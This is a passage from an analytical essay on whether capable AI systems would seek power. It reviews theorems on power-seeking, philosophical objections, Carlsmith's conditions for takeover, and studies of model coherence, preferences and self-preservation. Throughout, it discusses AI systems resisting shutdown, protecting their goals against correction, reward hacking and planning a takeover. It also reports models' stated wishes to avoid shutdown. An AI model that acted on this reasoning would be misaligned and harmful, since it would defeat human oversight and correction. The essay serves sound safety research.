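*FAQ*, a forum post, describes a more radical design called "goal agnosticism", which it defines as having no unconditional preferences about the world outside the system. A goal-agnostic system's values concern only which output it should give for each input. Since it already has complete control over its output, it wouldn't need any extra resources to satisfy them. But a user might give it an input for which the right output is a plan for taking over the world, so this design would do more to prevent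 rebellion than misuse.

Rules have problems of their own. Nearly every action has some tiny chance of contributing to a forbidden result, and an AI that refused to take any such chance couldn't do anything. Its designers could let it take small enough chances, but they would have to decide how small, and many small chances can add up to a large one. They would also have to define what each rule forbids. An AI forbidden to "take control" might still buy one company after another, or give such good advice that people gradually stopped making decisions for themselves.

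Mowshowitz argues that following rules wouldn't stop a system from seeking power. He thinks a system guided by virtues would conclude that it is good to grow more powerful, and that one guided by rules would conclude the same, within its restrictions, unless its designers had made it "rather dumb". He may be right about power in general, since even a hospital that obeys every law would like a bigger budget. But if the restrictions include a well-designed ban on taking control from people, the system could gain a good deal of power without ever becoming dominant.

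### Settling for a set standard

Engineers could also use Simon's idea of satisficing as a design, by building an AI that accepts the first plan whose expected value meets a set standard.

Suppose the tulip-growing AI, with no limits on its goals and no W, has a standard of 2.5. Leaving things as they are is worth 3, so it can accept that and stop looking. An attempt to take control with a 90% chance of success is worth 27, which also meets the standard, so the AI would accept that plan if it came up first. A satisficer doesn't need to take control, but nothing in its design prevents it from doing so. If its standard were 20, it would keep rejecting peaceful plans until it found a way of taking control that was at least two-thirds likely to work.

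A modest standard therefore helps most when the AI considers ordinary plans first. This seems achievable for routine work, because the usual method is normally the easiest plan to find. A modest standard is less reassuring for the problems people most want a very capable AI to solve, because the usual plans have already failed there.

### Drives that pull in different directions

If an AI has several drives, the way it combines them can affect whether it tries to take control. Suppose two drives favour taking control and a third, concern for people, opposes it. If the AI adds up the strength of each drive, the two may outweigh the third. If each drive has a veto, the third can prevent the attempt by itself. If different drives are active at different times, as in shard theory, the AI might begin an attempt while the third is inactive.

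Inner conflict probably protects better against long projects than against sudden, irreversible acts. The last arrangement sounds the most dangerous because, if the third drive has a 1% chance of being inactive each day, there is a 97% chance that it will be inactive at least once in a year. But taking control of the world would presumably take more than a day, and the third drive would soon be active again and could lead the agent to abandon the plan or warn someone about it.

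However, the conflict may not last. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complains in *ricraz's Shortform* that supporters of shard theory ignore the most interesting question about shards, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of them. His example is ordinary concern for others' welfare, which can develop into a strongly consequentialist part of the mind devoted to maximising everyone's welfare. Such a part needn't be hostile to anyone, but it would be much closer to an optimiser than the scattered feelings it grew out of. A less friendly drive might develop in the same way.

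Mowshowitz expects something similar. He thinks the psychological complexity of today's AI systems is a way of coping with their limitations, so a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and act more or less optimally, as people do when they become very good at something. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues instead that intelligence needs many values to stay balanced and adaptable in an unpredictable world. On that account, a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of them.

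The example of human experts supports Mowshowitz's view only up to a point. A chess player wastes fewer moves as she improves, but she doesn't love her children any less. However, we can't infer which values an AI would keep from the fact that having many values is useful.

### Whether an agent would protect changing goals

The calculations above also assume that the AI's goals stay the same. People's goals often change, and AI researchers have argued for years about whether a capable machine's goals would too.

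Omohundro gave the usual argument for goal stability, using his example of a chess robot. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* applies this argument to any agent that cares only about maximising a utility function. The argument explains why an agent with one fixed goal would keep it, but not why an agent would have a fixed goal.

One possible explanation is that an agent whose goals keep changing wastes effort. Imagine a machine that wants a field to be a meadow on weekdays and a car park at weekends. It would spend most of its time digging up what it had just laid. On Wednesday it would want to make the meadow permanent, and on Sunday the car park. It might settle on half a meadow and half a car park, and rewrite itself to want that. But this compromise works only if the machine cares on Wednesday about what will happen to the field on Sunday.

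Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that a rational agent has to care about keeping its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), they distinguish means-rationality (choosing suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis depends only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it hasn't yet failed before the change and the goal is no longer its own afterwards.

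Southan and his colleagues give the example of Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. If Southan and his colleagues are right, she hasn't been irrational on either day.

The argument is related to a philosophical dispute about people who intend an end but not the means they believe it requires. On the wide-scope view, such a person can become consistent by intending the means, giving up the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* notes an objection to treating these options as equal, because giving up the belief just to escape the inconsistency seems less rational than the other two. Giving up the end, however, seems reasonable.

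A critic in the online discussion of the paper answers with an example about painting a wall. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button, and she doesn't press it. The critic says her mistake happens on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues reply that means-rationality allows you to set yourself up to fail at a goal, as long as you will no longer have the goal when you fail. The critic responds that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not you ever experience the failure.

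The critic seems right about Marian if she wants a blue wall. If she wanted only to be someone who achieves whatever goals she has at the time, she could give up the goal of a blue wall without loss. Another commenter puts this difference into symbols. Let V₀ be the agent's present values, V₁ and V₂ its values on the next two days, and s₁ and s₂ the state of the world on those days. One kind of agent tries to maximise V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂), so it judges the future by its present values and will normally protect those values. The other kind tries to maximise V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂), so it judges each day by the values it will have on that day.

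The second kind of agent doesn't protect its goals. As the commenter points out, it would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. Marian could decide to want the wall to be whatever colour it already is. This would make the agent harmless, but also useless to anyone who wanted a wall painted, so developers would have little reason to build it on purpose.

Southan says that the paper assumes neither formula and doesn't predict what any agent will do. It claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. He also accepts that preserving a goal "can be instrumentally rational, and usually is". If a machine usually has a good reason to protect its goals, we should expect many machines to do so, even if the others aren't making a mistake. The paper is therefore a better argument against the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals than against the claim that most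 would.

*Instrumental Divergence* reaches a result between these two claims. Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were selected at random, and finds a bias towards choices that preserve those desires. This is weaker than Omohundro's rule that agents will preserve their desires unless someone has taken care to restrain them, but it favours the same behaviour.

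People are more attached to their goals than the sceptics' picture suggests. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review evidence that humans persist with goals they have chosen, often in ways that look irrational. They argue that this persistence saves mental effort, protects a goal from distractions, and keeps people motivated when there is no immediate reward. An AI working on a months-long task could benefit in at least the first two ways. So it might come to hold on to its goals without being an optimiser, and without reasoning about what would happen if they changed.

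We may not want an AI's goals to be unstable. An AI that protects a dangerous goal will resist correction, but an AI that cares about leaving humans in charge would have the same reason to protect that concern. If its W drifted from 27 to 12, an AI that would never have tried to take control would try as soon as its chances were better than even.

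## Do goals give an agent reason to seize power?

The tulip-growing AI had a reason to take control because the example assumed that more resources would help it achieve its goals. Several researchers have tried to prove the more general claim that most possible goals give an agent a reason to seek power. Philosophers who have examined these proofs mostly accept the mathematics, but doubt that it helps much in predicting what a real AI system would do.

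### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Suppose an AI can either shut down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or stay on and settle in whichever of three other states it likes best. We know nothing about its goals, so we give each of the four states an independent random reward, with no extra penalty for shutdown. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the AI does best by staying on three times in four. If staying on led to 99 states instead of three, the AI would do best by staying on 99 times in 100.

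Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wrote partly in response to people such as Pinker and LeCun, who think those who fear power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them. In the theorem, the tendency to seek power comes from how the agent's choices are structured, because an agent that keeps running can usually reach more states than one that has stopped.

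The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four numbers, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 9 goes to shutdown in 6 of these and to one of the other states in 18. Roughly, Turner and colleagues count an option as best for "most" reward functions if, whatever the numbers, it comes out ahead in at least as many arrangements as it comes out behind.

The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. A player who runs into a ghost gets stuck on a "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. So avoiding the ghost is best for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual scoring.

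Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as how well it could do from its current position, averaged over many possible goals. Gaining this kind of power is not always the best move. In one of their examples, the move that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly chosen reward functions, because it is a detour for the others.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that can see everything relevant and always acts optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. An agent that cared only about the next moment would compare shutdown with the first state it would enter by staying on, and with random rewards it would be equally likely to prefer either.

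Turner and colleagues note that real tasks rarely meet these conditions, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture that a patient enough agent would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say that nobody yet has a formal account of when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent act optimally. It is enough for its decision-making to be "retargetable", which means roughly that changing its goal would often switch its choice from a smaller set of options to a larger one. They found that many very different ways of making decisions, some far from optimal, have this property.

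This makes the result broader, but it also shows how much the result depends on counting final states. An AI that picked one of the four final states at random would also stay on three times in four, even though it had no reason to.

### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random, so it makes sense to ask which goals it could have after training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider every reward function that would have produced the same behaviour in training, and assume that the system ends up with one of these at random. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a program with the goal of getting the coin would have behaved the same as one with the goal of reaching the end. The trained program ran to the end even when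 the coin was elsewhere.

Suppose a trained system faces a new situation, where it can shut down or stay on and settle in one of three other states. Its goal gives shutdown a reward of 8, collected once, and the best of the other states a reward of 0.5, collected at every step the system stays there. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, and the other state takes one step longer to reach than shutdown, the repeated rewards are worth 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. This is less than 8, so the system shuts down.

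If we swap the two rewards, staying on is worth 9 × 8 = 72 and shutdown 0.5, so the system stays on. We can make a similar swap with each of the three states, so every goal that favours shutdown has three counterparts that favour staying on. These swaps don't change how the system behaves in training, because it never visited any of the four states there. At least three-quarters of the goals that fit the training therefore favour staying on. With n states instead of three, the proportion is at least n/(n + 1).

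Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, including that the system learns a goal, that it cares enough about later rewards, and that no reward is negative. They also assume that the new situation is so different from training that the system cannot get back to any state it visited there. If a company often trained its system to accept shutdown, shutdown would be familiar and the theorem wouldn't apply. But the first real chance to take control from humanity would presumably be unlike anything in training.

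The assumption of a random goal is harder to defend. It lets rewards be swapped freely between states, as if what a system values in one situation were unrelated to what it values in a similar one. But what a system learns in one situation usually carries over to similar ones. A driver who has learned to stop at red lights on a thousand streets will almost certainly stop at one on the next street, even though a goal of stopping everywhere except that street would fit all the earlier driving equally well. The theorem seems to be a good argument that training alone can't guarantee safe goals, but a poor way to estimate how often training will produce dangerous ones.

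### From useful power to catastrophe

Even a system that would do better by staying on might not try to take over. Thorstad argues that many agents might want power without pursuing it to the point of catastrophe, because their other values would stop them, just as his own values stop him from robbing a bank. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country seeking power won't necessarily destroy every competitor, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

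Thorstad describes two ways an AI's values could be bad enough to remove this restraint. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm. The second applies to the tulip-growing AI with a W of 27 once it stands to gain 30,000 units. Most misalignment would be much milder. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have little need to take over the world.

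People who expect worse often cite cases where training went wrong. In one simulation, developers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Thorstad thinks such examples come from systems too simple to understand what anyone wanted. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best language model, how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible if it were superintelligent, and then whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

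The model evidently understood why the plan was bad. That is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do with a real opportunity, because a machine, like the Go program in Häggström's reply, can classify an action as wrong without caring whether it is.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems address the wrong question. An AI's resistance to shutdown matters a great deal if the AI is already trying to disempower people, but it doesn't explain why the AI would try to do that. An agent that wants to save the whales could seek power, in the sense of being better able to achieve its goals. The objection seems right, but an AI that nobody could switch off would be worrying even if it had no further ambitions, because people would have lost their main way of correcting it.

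His next objection is that the theorem's own counting can also favour harmless behaviour. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the AI can move between but never leave, in each of which it counts different sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and staying on still leads to three, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland three times in four. The reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would enter Dreamland.

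If that conclusion is correct, the danger is easy to remove. If it isn't, that is presumably because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about equally. But then counting the states behind each door does little to help us predict which door the agent will choose, and we can't use the count to predict that it will avoid shutdown either. The second answer is surely right. It undermines the counting argument, but not Omohundro's less formal reasoning about the chess robot, which relies on what money and computers are useful for.

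Thorstad's last objection is that we can't predict an agent's behaviour from the ways its goals could be rearranged. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would make most rearrangements favour a crime. Yet the longer list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from learning and upbringing, which didn't assign them at random.

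The same could be true of an AI that learned its values from people, and Thorstad thinks this wouldn't require perfect training or a perfect ability to learn. But the AI's learned values might not hold in a situation as unusual as a chance to run the world. Very few people have had that chance, so we can't be sure how reliably human values would hold either.

### What randomly chosen desires favour

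Even if we chose an AI's desires at random, they might not lead it to seek power. Gallow finds that random desires would make a rational agent somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires and to keep more choices open. He finds no such tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as survival, resources and better technology.

In an earlier draft of the paper, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He randomly picks how much she values each way the world might turn out, independently of the others and without favouring any in advance. If she has just two options, whatever they are, she is equally likely to prefer either.

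When there are more options, the agent is more likely to choose one whose result is fairly certain. Suppose one act is sure to lead to a particular outcome, while another could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability. Averaging four random values tends to cancel out the extremes, so the uncertain act is less likely to be the best option, and also less likely to be the worst. The effect can be quite small. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, ordered from the act that leaves least to chance to the one that leaves most.

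Sia's preference for keeping choices open works much like the shutdown example. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are four prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in four, so she usually waits.

However, an agent that tends to keep its choices open may still risk death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if her desires are random, she is likely to play. Gallow also doubts that keeping choices open would lead Sia to eliminate humanity. People might threaten her, but a world without them might give her fewer decisions to make.

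Like Thorstad, he argues that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. For example, he won't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. People sometimes reply that a superintelligence could get rich while giving up very little that it values. But this assumes we know something about Sia's desires, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

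A commenter on the draft objected that most random desires would give an agent a reason to gain more control over the world early on and use it later. Gallow replied that his results support opposite conclusions here, because an early step that opens up more choices might also leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

The commenter answered that comparing plans in pairs doesn't show which kind of plan is likely to be best overall. If 99 of the 100 runners in a race are British and all are equally good, each has an even chance of beating any other, but the winner will probably be British. Similarly, an agent might be able to make a long series of small changes to the world, or first improve its technology and then make changes ten times as large. It may be equally likely to prefer either of two particular plans, but larger changes would let it get much closer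 to whatever it wants, so its best plan will probably start with improving its technology.

The commenter seems right that the best plans can have a strong tendency even when the odds between pairs of plans are even. Gallow's results therefore show that convergence doesn't follow from rationality alone, but it could still be common in a world like ours, where resources and technology have so many uses.

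It is also unclear what counts as helping with a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version of the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. A lottery ticket slightly raises your chance of being able to afford a house. If that is enough to promote the goal of owning one, then knowing what promotes that goal tells us very little about what house-hunters will do.

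### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney thinks the convergence argument is partly right. Like Gallow, he considers an agent with randomly chosen goals, but he assumes less about how they were chosen. Suppose one position lets the agent do everything that another would, and more. The first position is at least as good for every goal and better for some, so the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that position improves the agent's prospects whatever its goals, as extra money or computing power might, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

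Most real choices aren't like that, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two kinds of influence. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Or it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that the chosen outcome has a probability of 1/4 and each of the others has 1/12.

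An agent that hates one outcome and is perfectly happy with the other nine should rule out the one it hates. This guarantees it a good result, while the other kind of influence would leave a 1/12 chance of the hated outcome. An agent that cares only about getting one particular outcome should choose the other kind, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Neither option offers more power in a sense that predicts which one an agent with unknown goals would choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict such choices without more information about the agent's goals.

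The difficulty largely disappears when power is close to absolute. An agent with absolute power could bring about whichever of the ten outcomes it liked best, so both of these agents would want it. Tarsney shows that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. He therefore expects the convergence argument to be more predictive for AI systems that have a good chance of gaining such power than for systems with many rivals of similar strength. In a world like today's, seeking power is risky and can require an agent to give up other things it wants, such as a quiet life.

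This matters because dominance would come close to absolute power, so the argument's predictions are firmest for the outcome people fear most and much less definite for the smaller steps that might lead there. An AI might turn down extra money or influence for years because it wasn't worth the trouble, and still want control of everything if that became available. We could therefore take only limited comfort from an AI that had shown no interest in power while it had no chance of dominating anyone.

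Tarsney makes an exception for agents that already expect to do very well, or that would lose a great deal by seeking power. Suppose an agent's utility runs from 0 to 1, with absolute power giving it 1 and a failed attempt to seize power giving it 0. If it expects 0.6 from leaving people in charge, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 60%, and if it expects 0.95, the chance must be above 95%. People might therefore reduce the danger by giving an AI good prospects without a takeover, as well as by making a takeover harder.

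Tarsney doesn't work out when seeking power means taking it from others. He also sets aside agents that are averse to seeking power as such. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. But developers do know something about the agents they build, and can try to make the aversion more likely. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

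### Whether the danger lies in the plans or in the mind

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, has argued that the danger lies in the plans themselves. Suppose someone picked a random plan, favouring shorter ones, from all those that would achieve something far beyond present human abilities, such as inventing a way to run a copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. Bensinger thinks carrying out that plan would very probably kill everyone. Most such plans would involve gathering a lot of resources and removing a lot of obstacles, because doing so helps with almost any task that difficult. On this view, if an AI is good at finding plans that work, we can expect trouble from it without knowing much else about its mind.

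Turner, who helped prove the theorems about power, later argued against this view. He holds that instrumental convergence depends on assumptions about how an AI thinks and what moves it to act. Knowing every plan that would work isn't enough to predict which ones an AI would think of or want to carry out.

Suppose a fundraiser needs a million pounds for a hospital. Most of the schemes that would raise the money might be fraud, theft or blackmail, since there are so many ways to commit each. But she doesn't pick one at random. She thinks of a sponsored walk and a letter to a local businessman because she has learned to do those things, and she would reject blackmail if it occurred to her.

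Turner seems right that the conclusion needs a premise about the mind that makes the plan, but that premise might be true of some AI systems. If developers rewarded a system only for results, it could learn to search widely and judge plans only by whether they would work, and its plans might look more like the ones Bensinger describes. Bensinger's argument is also stronger for tasks that have no ordinary solution. If every sponsored walk has already failed, the fundraiser has to give up or consider something worse. An AI could also give up, but only if it cared enough about its methods to accept failure.

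### What an agent must be like before it seeks a takeover

Carlsmith has tried to spell out what would have to be true of an AI before it would make sense for it to seek a takeover. His conditions are roughly these:

- It can make sophisticated plans, using a good understanding of the world.
- Its plans actually govern what it does.
- It is consistent enough to carry a long plan through.
- Its search for plans includes ways of taking over.
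- It cares about what happens in the world as a result of its actions.
- It cares about results far enough in the future for a takeover to pay off in time.
- All things considered, it does better by its own standards if it tries to take over than if it does anything else.

An AI could be extremely capable and still fail to meet one of these conditions. A system might be able to plan a takeover if someone asked, but not use such plans to decide its own behaviour. Another might care only about finishing today's task, so controlling the world next year would be of no use to it. The fundraiser fails the condition about search as long as she never thinks of blackmail.

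The last condition depends on how likely the AI is to succeed, how much better control would be for it than the best peaceful alternative, and how bad failure would be. It also depends on how strongly the AI objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying to people or harming them. Two systems with identical goals could therefore behave differently because one had better opportunities, or because only one objected to lying.

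Carlsmith thinks the traditional argument is most persuasive when an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. An objection to killing might stop an AI that could take over only by killing people, but it wouldn't be enough to stop one that could also succeed by persuasion or by buying what it needed. When a takeover would be difficult and risky, whether the AI would attempt it depends much more on exactly what it wants and what else it could do.

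## What AI systems have been found to do

Researchers can already test whether existing AI systems meet some of Carlsmith's conditions, such as being consistent enough to carry out a long plan. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which learn first to predict human text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Studies of their consistency seem to contradict each other, mainly because they measure different things.

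### A survey about intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein ran his informal survey in 2023 to test an assumption he attributed to people who fear a takeover. The assumption is that a very intelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning it will pursue a well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He suspected the opposite, that getting smarter "makes you a hotter mess".

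Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 things to rank, including animals, famous people, institutions and AI models. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, which he described partly as how well a single fixed utility function would explain the thing's behaviour. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

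The people ranking intelligence mostly agreed, but those ranking coherence often didn't, so they may have understood the question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that we may find it harder to follow what intelligent creatures are doing, so a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look more erratic to us.

He also mentions a possibility that matters more for the question of dominance, which is that even if intelligence makes minds messier, it could also make them better at getting what they want. Suppose one system has 10 units of ability and applies 80% of them coherently, while another has 100 units and applies only 30% coherently. The second system is much messier, but it applies 30 units to its goals while the first applies only 8.

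### How much of a model's error is random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models instead of asking for opinions. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. They then calculated what they call error-incoherence:

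error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues compare repeating the same mistake to pursuing the wrong goal, and making inconsistent mistakes to an industrial accident.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option. If we write 1 for the option it picks and 0 for the other, its average answer is (0.6, 0.4), while the right answer is (1, 0). The squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 and the variance is 0.48, so the error-incoherence is 0.48 / (0.32 + 0.48), or 60%. The paper's main results use a different formula for error, but Hägele and colleagues report that this version gives similar results.

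They tested models available in the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

The clearest result was that more of the error came from variance when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might only mean that hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more scattered. Averaging many answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 would leave about 1/32 of it. A system acting in the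 world usually can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily.

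### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, objects that this kind of incoherence has little to do with whether a system pursues goals. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as almost completely incoherent even though it rarely erred, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The multiple-choice example has the same problem. If the model improves from 60% to 90% correct and still always picks the same wrong option when it errs, its error-incoherence rises from 60% to 90%.

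The post also disputes the emphasis on larger models being less coherent, because in most of the experiments their errors were about as consistent as those of smaller models, or more consistent. One of the researchers replied and agreed with some of the criticisms, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured, and that they hadn't studied whether a model's errors within a single attempt tend to go together. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied, especially for superintelligence.

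In the revised blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues refer to incoherent errors rather than incoherent models. They call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", and describe the result about length as their most robust finding. In the revised paper, they still predict that future AIs will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This seems to go further than the evidence allows. An AI could choose a different harmful plan each time someone switched it on, but then follow that plan through to the end. It would have high variance across attempts, but could still do great damage in any one of them.

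Hägele and colleagues give a more general reason to expect messy behaviour, which is that only a tiny fraction of all possible systems of this kind are optimisers. The reply in the forum post is that only a tiny fraction write grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. This reply seems right, and it resembles the earlier objection that developers don't choose programs at random.

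A commenter on the post finds the paper's premise strange, since AI companies are eager to do well on a measure of how long a task a model can complete, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a model can succeed at longer and longer tasks while its remaining failures become more scattered. The successes matter more for the argument from long tasks, which is about what it takes to finish a long task.

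Another commenter distinguishes two kinds of coherence. The first is how well the parts of a system work together, compared with how well they could. The second is the ability to organise many actions towards some end. Google is probably less coherent in the first sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but much more coherent in the second. The argument that an optimiser would dominate depends mostly on the second kind.

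### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether AI models' stated preferences were consistent. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

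They then looked for a utility function that would account for the choices. Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ², to allow for some randomness. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 84%.

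A fitted utility function described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Their utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

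*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the basic procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted rankings correctly predicted about 94% of choices not used in the fitting. But the study also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. A model may say quite consistently that it prefers one outcome to another without this preference giving it much incentive to bring that outcome about.

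Other researchers have questioned whether the preferences fit a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues treat choices that don't fit one as random noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this assumption with a stricter rule than the absence of cycles. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If it had one ranking and departed from it only because of noise of the same kind for every option, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The study finds significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset it examines, and concludes that no single ranking with this kind of noise could produce them.

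The film-goer who switched between three rankings would also break the rule, since she chose A over C only one-third of the time and the rule requires at least two-thirds. A language model might also switch between several rankings, which would be closer to plural motivation than to a single utility function with errors.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models' estimates of how much a person would pay for various things. If she would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, she should be indifferent between keeping the first and swapping it for the second plus £10. The models' answers did not fit this pattern, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can summarise them faithfully. These were judgements about other people's preferences, so they are weaker evidence about any preferences the models have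 themselves.

Research on humans similarly found that people's answers depended on whether they were asked to choose or to name a price. A model's ranking, like a person's, can be consistent without a far-reaching goal at the top.

Both sides can cite the content of the models' preferences as evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rated how much power each outcome would give an AI. Most models moderately favoured power that involved no coercion, and this didn't change with size. Larger models were generally strongly opposed to coercive power, though a few capable ones still favoured it. Larger models also tended to dislike outcomes in which their own strong preferences would be reversed, as we would expect from Omohundro's argument about goals. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

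### Motives that look human

Amodei argues that models pick up humanlike personas from the text they learn from. Mazeika and colleagues report some results that fit this idea. They found that larger models had more similar utilities, even across model families, and they suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text.

Larger models were also more like people, and less like ideal optimisers, in how they valued money over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount one to sixty months later. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and it fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues stress that such a curve gives considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting also led the impatient man to plan on waiting for £100 and then take £50.

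An AI that resembles people won't necessarily have good values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may answer that it has no preference between people of different countries. Its choices look more like the result of half-absorbed attitudes than a considered ranking of lives, but a system could still act on those attitudes.

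### Tests of shutdown and self-preservation

The simplest way to look for self-preservation in a model is to ask it about being switched off. Ethan Perez and colleagues did this with questionnaires in 2023. Larger models expressed a stronger wish to preserve their goals, and models with more training on human feedback more often expressed a wish to avoid shutdown. The second result seems important because developers use that training to make models more helpful and better behaved. However, the questionnaires did not test whether the models would act on their answers.

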